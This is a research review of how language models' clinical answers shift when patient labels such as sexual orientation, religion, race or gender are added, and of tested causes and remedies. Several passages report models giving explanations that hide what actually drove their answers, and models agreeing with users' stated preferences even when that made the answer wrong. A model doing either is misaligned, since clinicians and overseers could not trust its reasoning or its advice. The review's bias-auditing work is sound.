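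The losses in diagnostic accuracy are harder to trust. Seven very different changes each reduced accuracy by 5 to 9 points, so something besides the changes may have lowered the scores of all the altered cases. The researchers describe their rerun control for the advice questions but not for the diagnoses. The models they tested, including GPT-4 and Llama 3, are also old.

Distraction and group bias can occur together. After the researchers added extra spaces, which carry no information about gender, models made about 7% more errors for female patients than for male patients. An irrelevant sentence could likewise do more harm in cases about gay patients, so researchers should test neutral changes in both labelled and unlabelled cases.

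Chang and colleagues give an example in which a medically irrelevant fact appears in the model's reasoning. A 19-year-old basketball player came for a routine sports check with no complaints, and the first line of his notes mentioned that he was interested in cardiology. When asked which tests he needed, GPT-4o recommended an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, "especially given his interest in cardiology".

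The example shows that a model can treat a harmless personal detail as medical evidence even when no stereotype is involved. It's unclear whether the detail changed the recommendation, because some doctors offer electrocardiograms to young athletes anyway, and the researchers ran each prompt only once and had no version of this note without the interest in cardiology. They found related mistakes elsewhere, with models suggesting conditions from a patient's notes while overlooking more likely ones that the notes didn't mention.

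### Emergency records with known outcomes

UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026) describes a study, published in October 2026, that used real emergency records instead of invented cases. The researchers took records from two US hospitals, Stanford Medicine and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, and paired patients whose conditions looked similarly severe on arrival. Three open-source models then chose which patient in each pair was more likely to get worse and should have priority. The models did much better than chance before the researchers added any personal or social details.

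*Outcome-grounded effect of clinically stigmatizing information on large language model emergency triage prioritization*, by Philip Jarrett and colleagues in *npj Digital Medicine*, tests whether added details change which of two emergency patients a language model prioritizes. According to Alexander (2026), in *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first*, the researchers made 221,556 comparisons with 18 kinds of added detail. Only one patient in each pair later got worse, and the researchers added the detail to that patient's summary. Describing the patient as a frequent visitor to the emergency department turned the model's choice away from them in up to 9.4% of comparisons, and mentioning a history of psychiatric emergencies did so in up to 9.5%.

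This design is better than the vignette studies at ruling out the possibility that any added detail distracts models. Adding race, language or insurance status to a summary caused no consistent harmful shift. If models did worse whenever a summary contained an extra fact, these details should have caused one too.

The study also compared neutral and stigmatising descriptions, and the stigmatising version did more harm every time, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. But the paired descriptions don't always state the same facts. In one pair, the neutral version is "opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" and the stigmatising version is "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today". A patient who injected heroin today has different medical risks from one who is stable on treatment, so a model could reasonably answer differently even if both descriptions were equally polite.

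The recorded outcomes are a limited check on the models' answers because they show which patient got worse, but the added detail may not have been true of that patient. If a detail does predict who will get worse, a model that takes it into account could be reasoning well and still disagree with the recorded outcome. Neither account of the study mentions rerunning the unaltered pairs or adding a medically meaningless sentence, so the share of switches due to chance is also unclear. The details they list don't include sexual orientation or religion, so the study can't settle how models react to those labels.

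### A design that would separate the explanations

A better experiment would use labels that sound natural in a medical note. Doctors often record who a patient lives with, so researchers could compare "He lives with his husband" with "He lives with his wife". These sentences differ in one word, and neither sounds as odd as "The patient identifies as heterosexual". For religion, researchers could compare "He volunteers at his mosque" with "He volunteers at his church".

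| Versions to compare | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| The unaltered case with a rerun of itself | Random variation |
| "He is left-handed" with the unaltered case | The effect of any extra sentence |
| "He lives with his wife" with "He is left-handed" | The effect of mentioning a partner |
| "He lives with his husband" with "He lives with his wife" | The reaction to the group |

All the sentences should appear in the social history, and doctors should first confirm that none of them ought to change the answer. For female patients, the researchers would swap "husband" and "wife".

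Zhang (2026), in *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables*, used another control, writing each of 32 background details in a positive and a negative version. If both versions shift a model's answer in the same direction, the model is probably reacting to the mention of the subject. Researchers could test religion the same way, for example by comparing "He is religious" with "He is not religious".

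The researchers should name the comparison between "husband" and "wife" as their main test before they begin. They should also correct for the number of models and decisions they examine. The same versions would work for exam questions and referrals.

Testoni and Calixto already have ten answers to every version of every question, so part of this work needs no new experiment. Comparing two of the ten answers to the same unlabelled question would measure the noise floor directly. Scoring all ten instead of one would reduce the noise floor by a factor of about three, from 1.2 points to 0.4 for GPT-4.1-mini and from 2.6 to 0.8 for Llama-3.1-8B. If the gaps between "homosexual" and "heterosexual" stayed the same size, random variation between runs could not easily explain any of the nine.

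## Why do models react to these labels?

The best-supported explanation is that models learn associations with these labels from their training text, but no experiment has shown that these associations cause the reactions to "homosexual" or "Muslim" in medical cases. An extra sentence also distracts models, which explains part of the accuracy they lose on exam questions. Exam conventions, training for caution and medical fine-tuning may also contribute.

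### Associations in training text

If "gay" and "HIV" often appear together in the text a model learns from, the word "gay" makes HIV-related words more likely in the model's answer. A model trained on many articles about distress among sexual minorities may similarly link "bisexual" with mental health care, even when the patient's complaint is a cough.

These links can be much stronger in text than among patients, because writers usually mention orientation only when they think it matters. As an invented example, suppose that 100 of 1,000 gay men with kidney failure have a kidney disease caused by HIV. Doctors publish a report on each of the 1,000 men, and mention that he is gay in 80% of the reports on men with that disease and 5% of the others.

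| Cause of kidney failure | Patients | Reports that mention he is gay |
|---|---|---|
| HIV | 100 | 80 |
| Something else | 900 | 45 |

HIV caused the kidney failure in 10% of the patients, but in 64% (80 of 125) of the reports that mention sexual orientation. A model trained on these reports would learn a real association but greatly overestimate its strength.

Models exaggerate real differences between groups. In *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) had the open model OLMo-7B invent patients with particular diseases. Of the patients it invented with sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, 98% were female, although women make up about 64% of US patients. For multiple sclerosis, 94% of the invented patients were female, compared with 76% of US patients.

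The case in which GPT-5.1 wrongly attributed a gay patient's kidney failure to HIV fits this explanation. Models' written explanations also provide some evidence. Purkayastha and colleagues used an automated check to flag possible stereotypes in explanations about patients of different races and sexes. Of 3,128 flags, 514 concerned a link between a group and a disease, and 193 concerned assumptions about mental health. But 1,932 fell into a category called "Other", and no clinicians confirmed the flags.

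Omar and colleagues also suspect that the extra mental health referrals come from assumptions in the training data. In Phi-3.5-mini, one of the models they tested, the mental health score was about 8% lower for Arab and Asian patients than for the control. Specific associations can explain why labels have opposite effects better than a general reaction to minority groups, which would not produce both.

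If associations cause the errors, they should predict which wrong answers a model gives. OLMo's developers publish its training text, so researchers could count how often "gay" appears near the name of each disease, then see which diseases the model wrongly diagnoses when they describe the patient as gay. If those diseases appeared near "gay" no more often than others did, associations would be a poor explanation for the errors.

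### Exam convention

Exam writers seldom add irrelevant details, so a model trained on many exam questions may treat "The patient is Catholic" as a clue and favour an answer that would make it relevant. What the model associates with Catholicism could then determine which wrong answer it gives.

The evidence on why models react to these labels is indirect. In Testoni and Calixto's experiment, labels usually lowered accuracy more when placed just before the final question, where a decisive finding often appears, than when placed in the opening phrase. "Heterosexual" and the religious labels also lowered average accuracy, although they suggest few diagnoses.

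Adding "homosexual" lowered accuracy more when the researchers removed the answer options. These open-ended questions kept the original exam vignettes, so a model could still recognise them as exam questions. The larger drop therefore doesn't count against exam convention as an explanation.

Exam convention is a weaker explanation for the emergency-department results, because a habit of using every detail doesn't explain why the label "gay/lesbian" changed the answers about mental health but hardly affected those about tests or admission.

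No published study appears to have directly tested whether models react to these labels because they learned to treat them as clues to the correct answer. Testoni and Calixto excluded questions that already mentioned sexual orientation or religion, and researchers could check how often the correct answers to those questions depend on the patient's identity. If they rarely do, models would have had little reason to learn that such labels are clues.

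Researchers could also rewrite each exam question as an ordinary clinical note that includes irrelevant details, such as the patient's job and hobbies. If the label lowered accuracy just as much in the notes, exam convention would probably not be the cause.

### Training for caution

After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it further to give helpful and safe answers, often by rewarding the responses that people prefer. People may prefer answers that offer support to groups they see as vulnerable. The model could then learn to recommend a mental health assessment whenever a case mentions such a group.

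Caution would explain extra referrals better than it would explain exam errors, since it wouldn't lead a model to diagnose gout instead of osteoarthritis. But general caution towards disadvantaged patients doesn't fit all of the emergency results, because models recommended fewer tests for low-income patients, and Phi-3.5-mini recommended fewer mental health assessments for Arab and Asian patients. To fit these results, the caution would have to apply mainly to certain groups and to mental health.

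Safety training may also hide a stereotype without removing it. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (Hirsch, Elichiry and colleagues, 2026) tested word associations in seven models, in English and Spanish. The models linked negative words about appearance, risk and truthfulness more strongly with transgender people than with cisgender people. This suggests that such associations can survive safety training, but it doesn't show that the training causes unnecessary referrals.

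Some developers release a model both before and after this training. Researchers could give both versions the same emergency cases and measure how much the probability each assigns to "indicated" differs between gay and unlabelled patients. If the difference were just as large before the training, caution couldn't be its main cause.

### Medical fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a narrower set of material. Fine-tuning on medical text may strengthen the model's link between identity and disease, because such text often mentions orientation when discussing particular infections. Fine-tuning can also make a model less stable in general.

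Medical fine-tuning may make models react more strongly to these labels. The main reason to suspect this is that OpenBioLLM-70B lost 7.2 points with the label "homosexual", more than twice as much as the general-purpose Llama-3.1-70B. But Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B, which is also fine-tuned for medicine, lost no more than the general-purpose Llama-3.1-8B.

Developers built both medical models from Llama 3, an earlier release than Llama 3.1, so neither pair is a true before-and-after comparison. When questions had no label, OpenBioLLM-70B was also less accurate and less confident than Llama-3.1-70B, so more of its answers were probably close calls that an added sentence could change.

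Earlier work on race and gender doesn't show a consistent effect either. *Bias patterns in the application of LLMs for clinical decision support* (Poulain, Fayyaz and Beheshti, 2024) tested eight models and concluded that medical models weren't necessarily less biased than general ones. For three of five types of pain, the medical model Meditron was less likely to recommend pain relief for Hispanic women than for some other groups. Another medical model, Palmyra-Med, favoured Hispanic women for one type. Each type had only ten cases, and the researchers compared many pairs of groups, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

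The effect of fine-tuning may depend on the training material. In *How Can We Diagnose and Treat Bias in Large Language Models* (2024), Benkirane, Kay and Perez-Ortiz fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on difficult medical cases with a balanced mix of genders and ethnicities. The fine-tuning reduced some biases but introduced others, particularly between ethnic groups.

The simplest test would be to run the original Llama 3 70B on Testoni and Calixto's questions. If it also lost about seven points, medical fine-tuning wouldn't explain OpenBioLLM-70B's result.

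### GPT-4o's explanations for 40 referrals

Omar and colleagues questioned GPT-4o about 40 cases in which it had recommended a mental health assessment for a labelled patient but not for the control. They recorded whether the model openly cited the patient's identity in its explanation. They also checked whether the model reversed its recommendation when they removed the label or drew attention to it.

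| Did the explanation openly cite identity? | Cases | Recommendations reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 30 | 20 (67%) |
| No | 10 | 4 (40%) |

GPT-4o often explained that LGBTQIA+ and unhoused patients are more vulnerable to mental health problems, that healthcare tends to overlook these problems, and that it was important not to miss one. When it kept its recommendation, it cited symptoms, stress or the emergency setting.

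The numbers are too small to support Omar and colleagues' conclusion that bias is harder to correct when the model doesn't openly cite identity. If the true reversal rates were the same, a gap at least as large as the one they observed would still occur about one time in six.

The explanations may not show why the answers changed. They seem to point to training for caution, or to an association between minority groups and distress, but a model writes its explanation after it has answered, and the explanation need not match the process that produced the answer. Asking a model about identity can also lead it to mention identity in its explanation. Each model had answered only once per version, so some of the 40 differences may have been random, and GPT-4o could have given a plausible reason for those too.

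A reversal is also weak evidence, because models tend to change their answers when challenged. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research by Sharma and colleagues in which models systematically agreed with users' stated preferences, even when that made the answer wrong. GPT-4o might therefore abandon a sound recommendation as readily as a biased one.

To check this, researchers could use the same words to challenge assessments that GPT-4o recommended for unlabelled patients who clearly needed them. In the study, GPT-4o reversed 24 of the 40 recommendations (60%). If it also reversed about 60% of these justified recommendations, we could learn nothing from the original reversals about the effect of identity.

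### Does written reasoning reveal the cause?

A model's written reasoning sometimes reveals a stereotype, but it can also leave out the detail that most affected the answer. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) tested this on MedQA questions by estimating how much each detail affected a model's answer and comparing that with how often the model's explanations mentioned the detail.

Claude's explanations for one question would have misled a doctor about what influenced its answer. The patient's mental state on arrival had the largest effect, at 0.32, but the explanations never mentioned it. At least 96% of them mentioned the patient's vital signs and refusal of further treatment, which had effects of 0.10 or less.

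A model can answer correctly and still give an inaccurate explanation of why it chose that answer. In tests of clinical decision support, *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) found that models' explanations often matched the real causes of their answers less well when the answers were correct than when they were incorrect.

*Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* describes an experiment by Turpin and colleagues in which models gave stereotyped answers, then justified them without mentioning the group that had influenced the answers.

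Sometimes the stereotype is explicit in a model's reasoning. *MIRAGE* (2026) examined how six models reasoned about Muslims in non-medical contexts. One prompt described a Muslim man entering a shop with a backpack and asked the model to continue the story. Among the reasoning texts that ended in a stereotyped answer, 34.2% cited a supposed statistical fact about Muslims, so looking only for such claims would miss the other two thirds.

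It is less clear whether reasoning makes stereotypes worse. According to *MIRAGE*, one way reasoning amplifies bias is by using group statistics, but a model might give the same stereotyped answer without reasoning. Poulain and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning in older models instead reduced differences by race and gender in decisions about pain relief. None of these studies tests whether reasoning changes medical answers for gay or religious patients.

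### Changing the patient's identity inside the model

Researchers can also look for causes in a model's activations, the numbers it calculates while processing text. If changing the activations that represent a patient's identity changes the answer, that is better evidence of a cause than the model's own explanation of its answer.

Ahsan and colleagues ran OLMo-7B on "The patient is Male" or "The patient is Female", copied activations from that sentence, and inserted them while the model processed a hospital note with no gendered words. They repeated this for 1,000 notes about patients with anxiety and asked the model whether each patient was at risk of depression.

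The model answered yes 3.5 percentage points more often with the "female" activations than with the "male" ones. In a similar test, it answered yes 8.25 points more often with "Black" than with "white". Writing the patient's identity in the prompt instead produced differences of 3.6 and 4.3 points. Gender was easy to locate in a few of the model's layers, while race was more spread out.

In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) used a sparse autoencoder, which separates a model's activations into features that often correspond to recognisable ideas. In Google's Gemma 2 models, the feature most associated with Black patients was also active on words about cocaine, gunshot wounds and incarceration.

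The researchers then boosted this feature while the models judged whether patients might become belligerent. The share of patients judged to be at risk rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Boosting a feature for white patients lowered the share by 1 point in the smaller model and raised it by 9 in the larger one. The models had to state the patient's race at the start of each answer, but race never appeared as a factor in the reasoning that followed.

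This is direct evidence that a model can link an identity with a damaging stereotype without mentioning the link in its reasoning. But the size of the effect is hard to interpret because the feature also represents incarceration and violence, so boosting it may do more than signal that the patient is Black.

In a simple task where the smaller model invented cases of cocaine abuse, removing the feature lowered the share of Black patients from 88% to 46%. On more realistic tasks, such as assessing a patient's risk from hospital notes, removing several race-related features changed the models' preference between "yes" and "no" by less than 3%. Ahsan and Wallace suggest that race may be more entangled with medical concepts in these tasks.

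Hu, Li and Gao (2026) also found in *Tracing the Latent Threads* that information about race and ethnicity is spread across many parts of a model. They asked three models to infer a patient's race from clues in clinical notes, such as language or country of origin. Changing selected neurons, the individual units in a model, corrected many of the most common mistakes but left some of the bias. The researchers didn't test whether the same neurons affect diagnosis or treatment.

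These medical studies cover only race, ethnicity and gender. Gamboa, Feng and Lee (2026) include sexual orientation and religion in *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, but they use general questions about stereotypes. They identified neurons that made a stereotyped answer more likely than the alternative, then switched those neurons off.

On a separate test covering seven kinds of bias, the average score fell from 0.47 to 0.07 in Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.60 to 0.47 in a Gemma model and from 0.39 to 0.29 in an Olmo model. This suggests that a fairly small set of neurons can contribute to stereotyped answers. But a model that answered at random would also score close to zero, so a lower score is useful only if the model can still answer other questions well.

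Researchers could adapt these methods to the labels in Testoni and Calixto's experiment by inserting activations from "The patient is gay" or "The patient is heterosexual" into cases that mention neither, then checking whether features linked to HIV or distress become more active. If switching off those features didn't prevent the new errors, association would be a much weaker explanation.

### Do clinicians react in the same way?

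If doctors respond to a label the way models do, models may have learned the response from notes and articles that doctors wrote. But no good experiment appears to have given clinicians and models the same cases with the same sexual-orientation label.

Omar and colleagues write that clinicians also flag LGBTQIA+ patients disproportionately for mental health needs. They cite a cross-national survey of mental disorders and a review of research on prejudice and stress, but neither tests whether clinicians treat LGBTQIA+ patients differently from otherwise identical patients.

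For religion, the closest comparison is the crisis-hotline experiment by Adam and colleagues, in which clinicians without AI advice showed no bias against Muslim men. The researchers deliberately biased the model they used, so the experiment doesn't show how an ordinary model would respond to the same calls.

Models match people more closely in how they respond to stigmatising language in medical notes. *Artificial Intolerance* (2026) found that such language made all nine models tested favour less intensive care, and compares this with a similar bias that Goddu and colleagues had found in human practitioners. But the word "gay" may simply state a fact about the patient, without the writer's disapproval that stigmatising language conveys.

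Researchers could compare clinicians with models directly by randomly assigning clinicians to read one of Omar and colleagues' emergency cases with "gay", "heterosexual" or no label, and asking whether the patient needs a mental health assessment. About 700 clinicians per version would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 15% in the share who recommend one. If the label changed the models' answers but not the clinicians', selective reporting or later training would be a more likely source of the models' behaviour than biased clinical decisions.

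## Do newer models, better prompts or removing the label solve the problem?

None of these reliably solves the problem. Newer models' answers still change when an identity label is added, and better prompts help some models but not others. Removing the label also removes information that some patients' care depends on. Researchers have tested most prompts and training methods only on other traits, such as race, gender and wealth.

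### Newer models

In *New Model, Old Risks*, Omar and colleagues repeated their emergency-department experiment on GPT-5, using 500 cases, 32 labels and an unlabelled control. For several LGBTQIA+ labels, GPT-5 recommended mental health screening in every case, whereas GPT-4o had recommended it in 41 to 73% of cases for similar groups. GPT-5 also rated several marginalised groups as more urgent, but recommended less advanced testing for them. The researchers found that GPT-5 did not improve on GPT-4o and did worse on several measures.

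The effect of the labels depends on how often GPT-5 recommended screening for unlabelled patients, and the study's abstract doesn't give that rate. If the rate was 20%, the labels added 80 percentage points. If it was 95%, they added only 5, and the main problem is that GPT-5 recommends screening for almost everyone. The comparison with GPT-4o has the same weakness, because GPT-5 may recommend more screening for all patients.

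Other experiments can't supply the missing control rate. OpenEvidence recommended screening for 9% of unlabelled patients in *Asymmetric sociodemographic disparity in evidence-grounded clinical AI*, but it is a different system and answered only 100 cases. For GPT-4o, the figures published in 2024 imply a control rate of 15% or 44%, depending on which label's result is used to calculate it.

With these labels, GPT-5 recommended screening in all 500 cases, whatever the symptoms, so a doctor couldn't use its answers to tell which patients need help. Recommending screening so widely may do little harm if the screening is a few questions, but not if it is a psychiatric interview.

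OpenEvidence bases its answers on medical literature, but the screening it recommended still differed greatly between labels. A review of 193 of its written explanations also found differences in structure and tone, which wouldn't show up in a count of recommendations.

Models that reason before answering can also exaggerate differences between groups. In *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, Docking, Li and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini invent 36,000 patients across 18 medical conditions. They compared the patients' race and gender with US statistics, and counted a difference of more than 20 percentage points as significant.

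| Measure | GPT-4 (earlier study) | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median excess of Black patients, points | 15 | 44 | 31 |
| Conditions that misrepresented at least one race | 12 of 18 | 14 of 18 | 16 of 18 |
| Conditions that misrepresented gender | 12 of 18 | 10 of 18 | 12 of 18 |

In a sample of 20 cases, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning cited links between diseases and groups but no rates. The study doesn't show that reasoning caused the exaggeration, because the models also differ from GPT-4 in other ways. It covers only race and gender. A model that invents stereotypical patients may also still diagnose real ones correctly.

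The most recent tests also leave out patients' sexual orientation and religion. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (November 2026) covers models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen families, but varies only race and sex. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* varies race, sex and barriers to care. GPT-5.1 appears to be the newest named model that researchers have tested with both orientation and religion in medical cases, and they didn't use its reasoning mode.

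The pain study also shows how a test can make a model look unbiased. In a pilot, the researchers asked four models to judge how severe a patient's pain was, and the cases included the patient's own pain rating. Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 copied that rating every time. Three of the four models showed no difference between groups, but the test was unlikely to reveal one when the rating was included. The researchers left the rating out of the main experiment.

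### The case for removing the label

If a label makes answers worse, a hospital could delete it before the model reads the note. In the exam experiment, deleting the label would restore all the lost accuracy, because the question would then be identical to the unlabelled control.

Testoni and Calixto give three reasons why this isn't enough:

- The information can matter for care.
- Models can often infer it from other details, such as family history or the way a note is written.
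- A safe model should give stable answers when harmless details change.

The strongest objection to deleting labels from every note is that some care depends on them. A model that doesn't know a man has male partners may leave out the throat and rectal tests he needs. This objection is weak for tasks in which the labels never matter, such as checking whether a drug dose suits a patient's kidney function.

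A rough calculation shows how the task determines whether keeping or deleting the label causes more errors. Suppose a clinic sees 1,000 gay patients. When orientation is irrelevant, assume the label causes errors in 2.7% of cases, the average loss in the exam experiment. When orientation is relevant, assume deleting the label causes errors in half of cases (an invented figure) and keeping it causes none.

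| Patients whose orientation matters | Extra errors if the label stays | Extra errors if the clinic deletes it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 27 | 5 |
| 50 | 26 | 25 |
| 200 | 22 | 100 |

Under these assumptions, deleting the label helps only if orientation matters for fewer than about 5% of patients. For religion, the threshold would be below 2%, because religious labels lowered accuracy less. The errors may also not be equally serious, since giving red blood cells to a patient who refuses them is much worse than most wrong exam answers.

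As the second objection shows, deleting labels will not remove every clue to a patient's orientation or religion. A note may mention a man's husband, or a patient's plan to fast during Ramadan. Removing these details could hide who will care for the man at home or when the patient can take tablets. Incomplete deletion could still prevent many errors if indirect clues affect models less than explicit labels do, but researchers have not yet measured this for orientation or religion.

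Some answers change even when the prompt contains no label to remove. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) found that clinical models were less accurate when patients told their own stories, even though the stories stated no race or income. The models may have inferred something about the patients, or the extra non-medical content may have reduced their accuracy.

Testoni and Calixto consider the third objection the most important. It is a good reason to demand better models, but a hospital must decide how to use the models it has now. It can delete irrelevant labels and still test whether the model handles them well. But a hospital that relies on deletion may skip those tests, and then it won't know how the model reacts when a label gets through.

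Privacy is also a good reason to withhold irrelevant information, even from a model whose answers it would never change. A company that helps a hospital calculate drug doses does not need to know which patients are gay or Muslim. The doctor would still have the full record, and so would the model for tasks that need it.

A hospital could also run the model with and without the label and ask a doctor to review any case where the answers differ. This keeps relevant information available and would catch some unjustified changes. But up to about 7% of GPT-5.1's exam answers might change on a rerun of the same question, so chance would cause many of the differences.

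### Telling the model to ignore irrelevant details

Anyone who uses a model can add a prompt, and doing so costs less than retraining. Bhansali, Westover and Goldenholz (2025), in *Is it possible to vaccinate AI against bias?*, tested a prompt on six models with two invented epilepsy cases. One case required a diagnosis and the other a decision on whether to change the patient's treatment. Each had two versions, one about an affluent man and one about a poor woman. The prompt was an instruction to consider what would happen if the irrelevant facts were different, then answer with those facts removed.

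The researchers ran every version ten times per model. The table gives the number of correct answers out of ten for the diagnosis.

| Model | Man, no prompt | Woman, no prompt | Man, with prompt | Woman, with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 7 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| GPT-5.2 | 8 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10 | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| Kimi-K2 | 4 | 0 | 8 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
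| Grok 4.1 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 35 of 60 | 8 of 60 | 41 of 60 | 25 of 60 |

The prompt narrowed the overall gap from 45 percentage points to 27, but almost all of the improvement came from Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. In the other four models combined, the man's lead fell only from 17 correct answers to 16. The gap widened in three of them, but changes this small could be due to chance. For instance, Sonnet 4.5 went from three correct answers for the woman to none.

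Grok 4.1's gap narrowed mainly because the model got worse at diagnosing the man, so a hospital that measured only the gap would mistake this for an improvement.

On the treatment question, the prompt narrowed the overall gap from 25 points to 8 and raised accuracy from 51% to 63%. Claude Opus 4.5 answered every version correctly with or without the prompt.

Bhansali and colleagues describe the gap as socioeconomic, but the two versions also differ in sex and place of origin. The woman in the diagnosis case is an undocumented immigrant from Mexico who "smells terrible", while the man is a banker from Texas. Sex is also somewhat relevant to this diagnosis, because seizures with a psychological cause are more common in women. Two cases are too few to show which detail mattered or how well the prompt would work elsewhere.

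Models can also fail to follow such instructions. In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, the prompt said that race, insurance, housing and certain other facts shouldn't affect a child's urgency rating. Adding one of these facts still changed Qwen2.5-7B's rating in 16.02% of comparisons. The researchers turned off random word choice, so ordinary variation between runs is unlikely to explain the changes. But they included the instruction in every test, so the study can't show how much it helped.

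Benkirane and colleagues found no prompt that worked consistently across models and groups. One instruction to avoid bias nearly removed GPT-4 Turbo's skew between ethnic groups but lowered accuracy by 3.8 points for men and 3.9 for women. Adding step-by-step reasoning to the instruction increased the skew between genders in Llama 3.

A prompt can work well against invented medical facts, which are a different kind of misleading detail. When Omar and colleagues inserted one into each case, GPT-5 accepted or elaborated on it in 65% of runs. Adding one instruction to the prompt reduced this to 7.67%. The abstract doesn't report a similar test for identity labels. A false medical fact may be easier for a model to identify than a true but irrelevant fact about the patient.

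### Prompts that ask for fairness

Asking a model to consider fairness can make it mention identities that aren't in the case. Mardian and Liu (2026), in *Demographic Injection in Medical Language Models under Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion Prompts*, added a sentence about equity to medical questions that contained no demographic details relevant to that sentence. Across 47 models, the share of answers that introduced unstated demographic details rose from 0.7% to 33.1%. With an irrelevant instruction instead, the share stayed at 0.7%, so the extra text alone didn't cause the increase.

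In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was given the case of a 40-year-old woman with a painless swelling in her neck. Without an instruction to account for disparities affecting groups that included LGBTQ+ patients, the model correctly diagnosed silent thyroiditis, a temporary inflammation of the thyroid gland. With the instruction, it discussed disease rates in Black and Hispanic women and chose Hashimoto's thyroiditis, a different thyroid disease.

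Such errors were uncommon. Most of the added details were general statements about populations, and average accuracy fell only from 72.8% to 72.0%. Mardian and Liu report that added details changed 2.4% of answers, nearly always to a wrong option. That should have lowered accuracy by about 2.4 points unless other answers improved. The language model that judged the answers may also have wrongly attributed some errors to the added details.

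Rates ranged from 14% to 56% depending on how the equity instruction was worded. The study didn't test whether these instructions reduce bias when a case does state the patient's identity, so they could still help there. But a hospital should test the exact instruction it plans to use.

### Training models to give stable answers

Ji and colleagues, who found more GPT-4 errors for "LGBT+" patients, also proposed a training method called EquityGuard. *Counterfactual Auditing* describes it as a form of contrastive learning, which teaches a model which inputs to treat as similar and which as different. A model represents each case as a list of numbers, and training can move two lists closer together or further apart. A common version of contrastive learning uses this penalty:

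penalty = max(0, distance to similar case − distance to different case + margin)

Here the similar case would be the same vignette with a label added, and the different case would be another patient's. In an invented example with distances of 0.6 and 0.9 and a margin of 0.5, the penalty is 0.2. If training reduces the first distance to 0.3, the penalty falls to zero and the label has less influence on how the model represents the case.

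Ji and colleagues applied EquityGuard to medical questions and to matching patients with clinical trials, and report more equal results across groups. This is the most relevant training experiment for sexual orientation, but the improvement may not be the same for every group. Also, if the label makes no difference to the answer in any training pair, the model may learn to ignore it even when it should change the patient's care.

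When Benkirane and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on 1,409 balanced examples, one bias shrank and another grew. The table shows, in percentage points, how much accuracy with each label differed from accuracy with no gender or no ethnicity stated.

| Label | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Female | +2.5 | −2.5 |
| Male | +0.9 | −3.5 |
| Arab | −1.0 | +5.5 |
| Asian | −3.5 | +2.5 |
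| Black | +2.5 | −2.4 |
| Hispanic | −1.5 | +2.5 |
| White | −3.5 | +1.5 |

After training, the accuracy gap between men and women shrank from 1.6 points to 1.0, but the range across ethnic groups grew from 6.0 to 7.9. Answers for Black patients went from the most accurate to the least accurate. Even the improvement for gender is doubtful, because it appears only when men and women are compared with each other. Compared with the unlabelled control, describing the patient as female changed accuracy as much after training as before, though in the opposite direction, and describing the patient as male changed it more than before.

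The pediatric triage study had more success by training Qwen2.5-7B on the task. The training data included 245 expert-written cases and more than 117,000 cases written by a language model, with urgency ratings from nurses. After training, adding a social fact changed the model's rating in 5.27% of comparisons, down from 16.02%. A model that is better at a task may give fewer borderline answers that an irrelevant fact could change.

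But a model can give stable answers and still be useless for triage, for example by giving every child the same rating. Training a model on nurses' ratings could also teach it the nurses' biases, which would remain even if adding a label no longer changed its answers.

Chang and colleagues suggest that clinicians collect examples of good answers about LGBTQIA+ health. Training on these could teach a model to tell when identity matters, but the researchers didn't test this.

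### Which remedies have researchers tested on orientation or religion?

| Remedy | Sexual orientation | Religion | Other traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer models | Yes, up to GPT-5.1 | Yes, up to GPT-5.1 | Race, gender, income, housing |
| Removing the label | Only as the unlabelled control | Only as the unlabelled control | Same |
| Asking the model to reconsider | Among 40 GPT-4o referrals | No | Gender identity, housing |
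| Prompt to ignore irrelevant details | No | No | Wealth, sex and origin together; social facts in triage |
| EquityGuard | As part of "LGBT+" | No | Race, gender, income, disability |
| Other fine-tuning | No | No | Gender, ethnicity, social facts in triage |

Gamboa and colleagues tested their method of switching off neurons for both orientation and religion, but they used general questions about stereotypes, not medical cases. The evidence on religion in medical cases therefore covers only newer models and the unlabelled control. GPT-5.1 still lost a little accuracy with each religious label.
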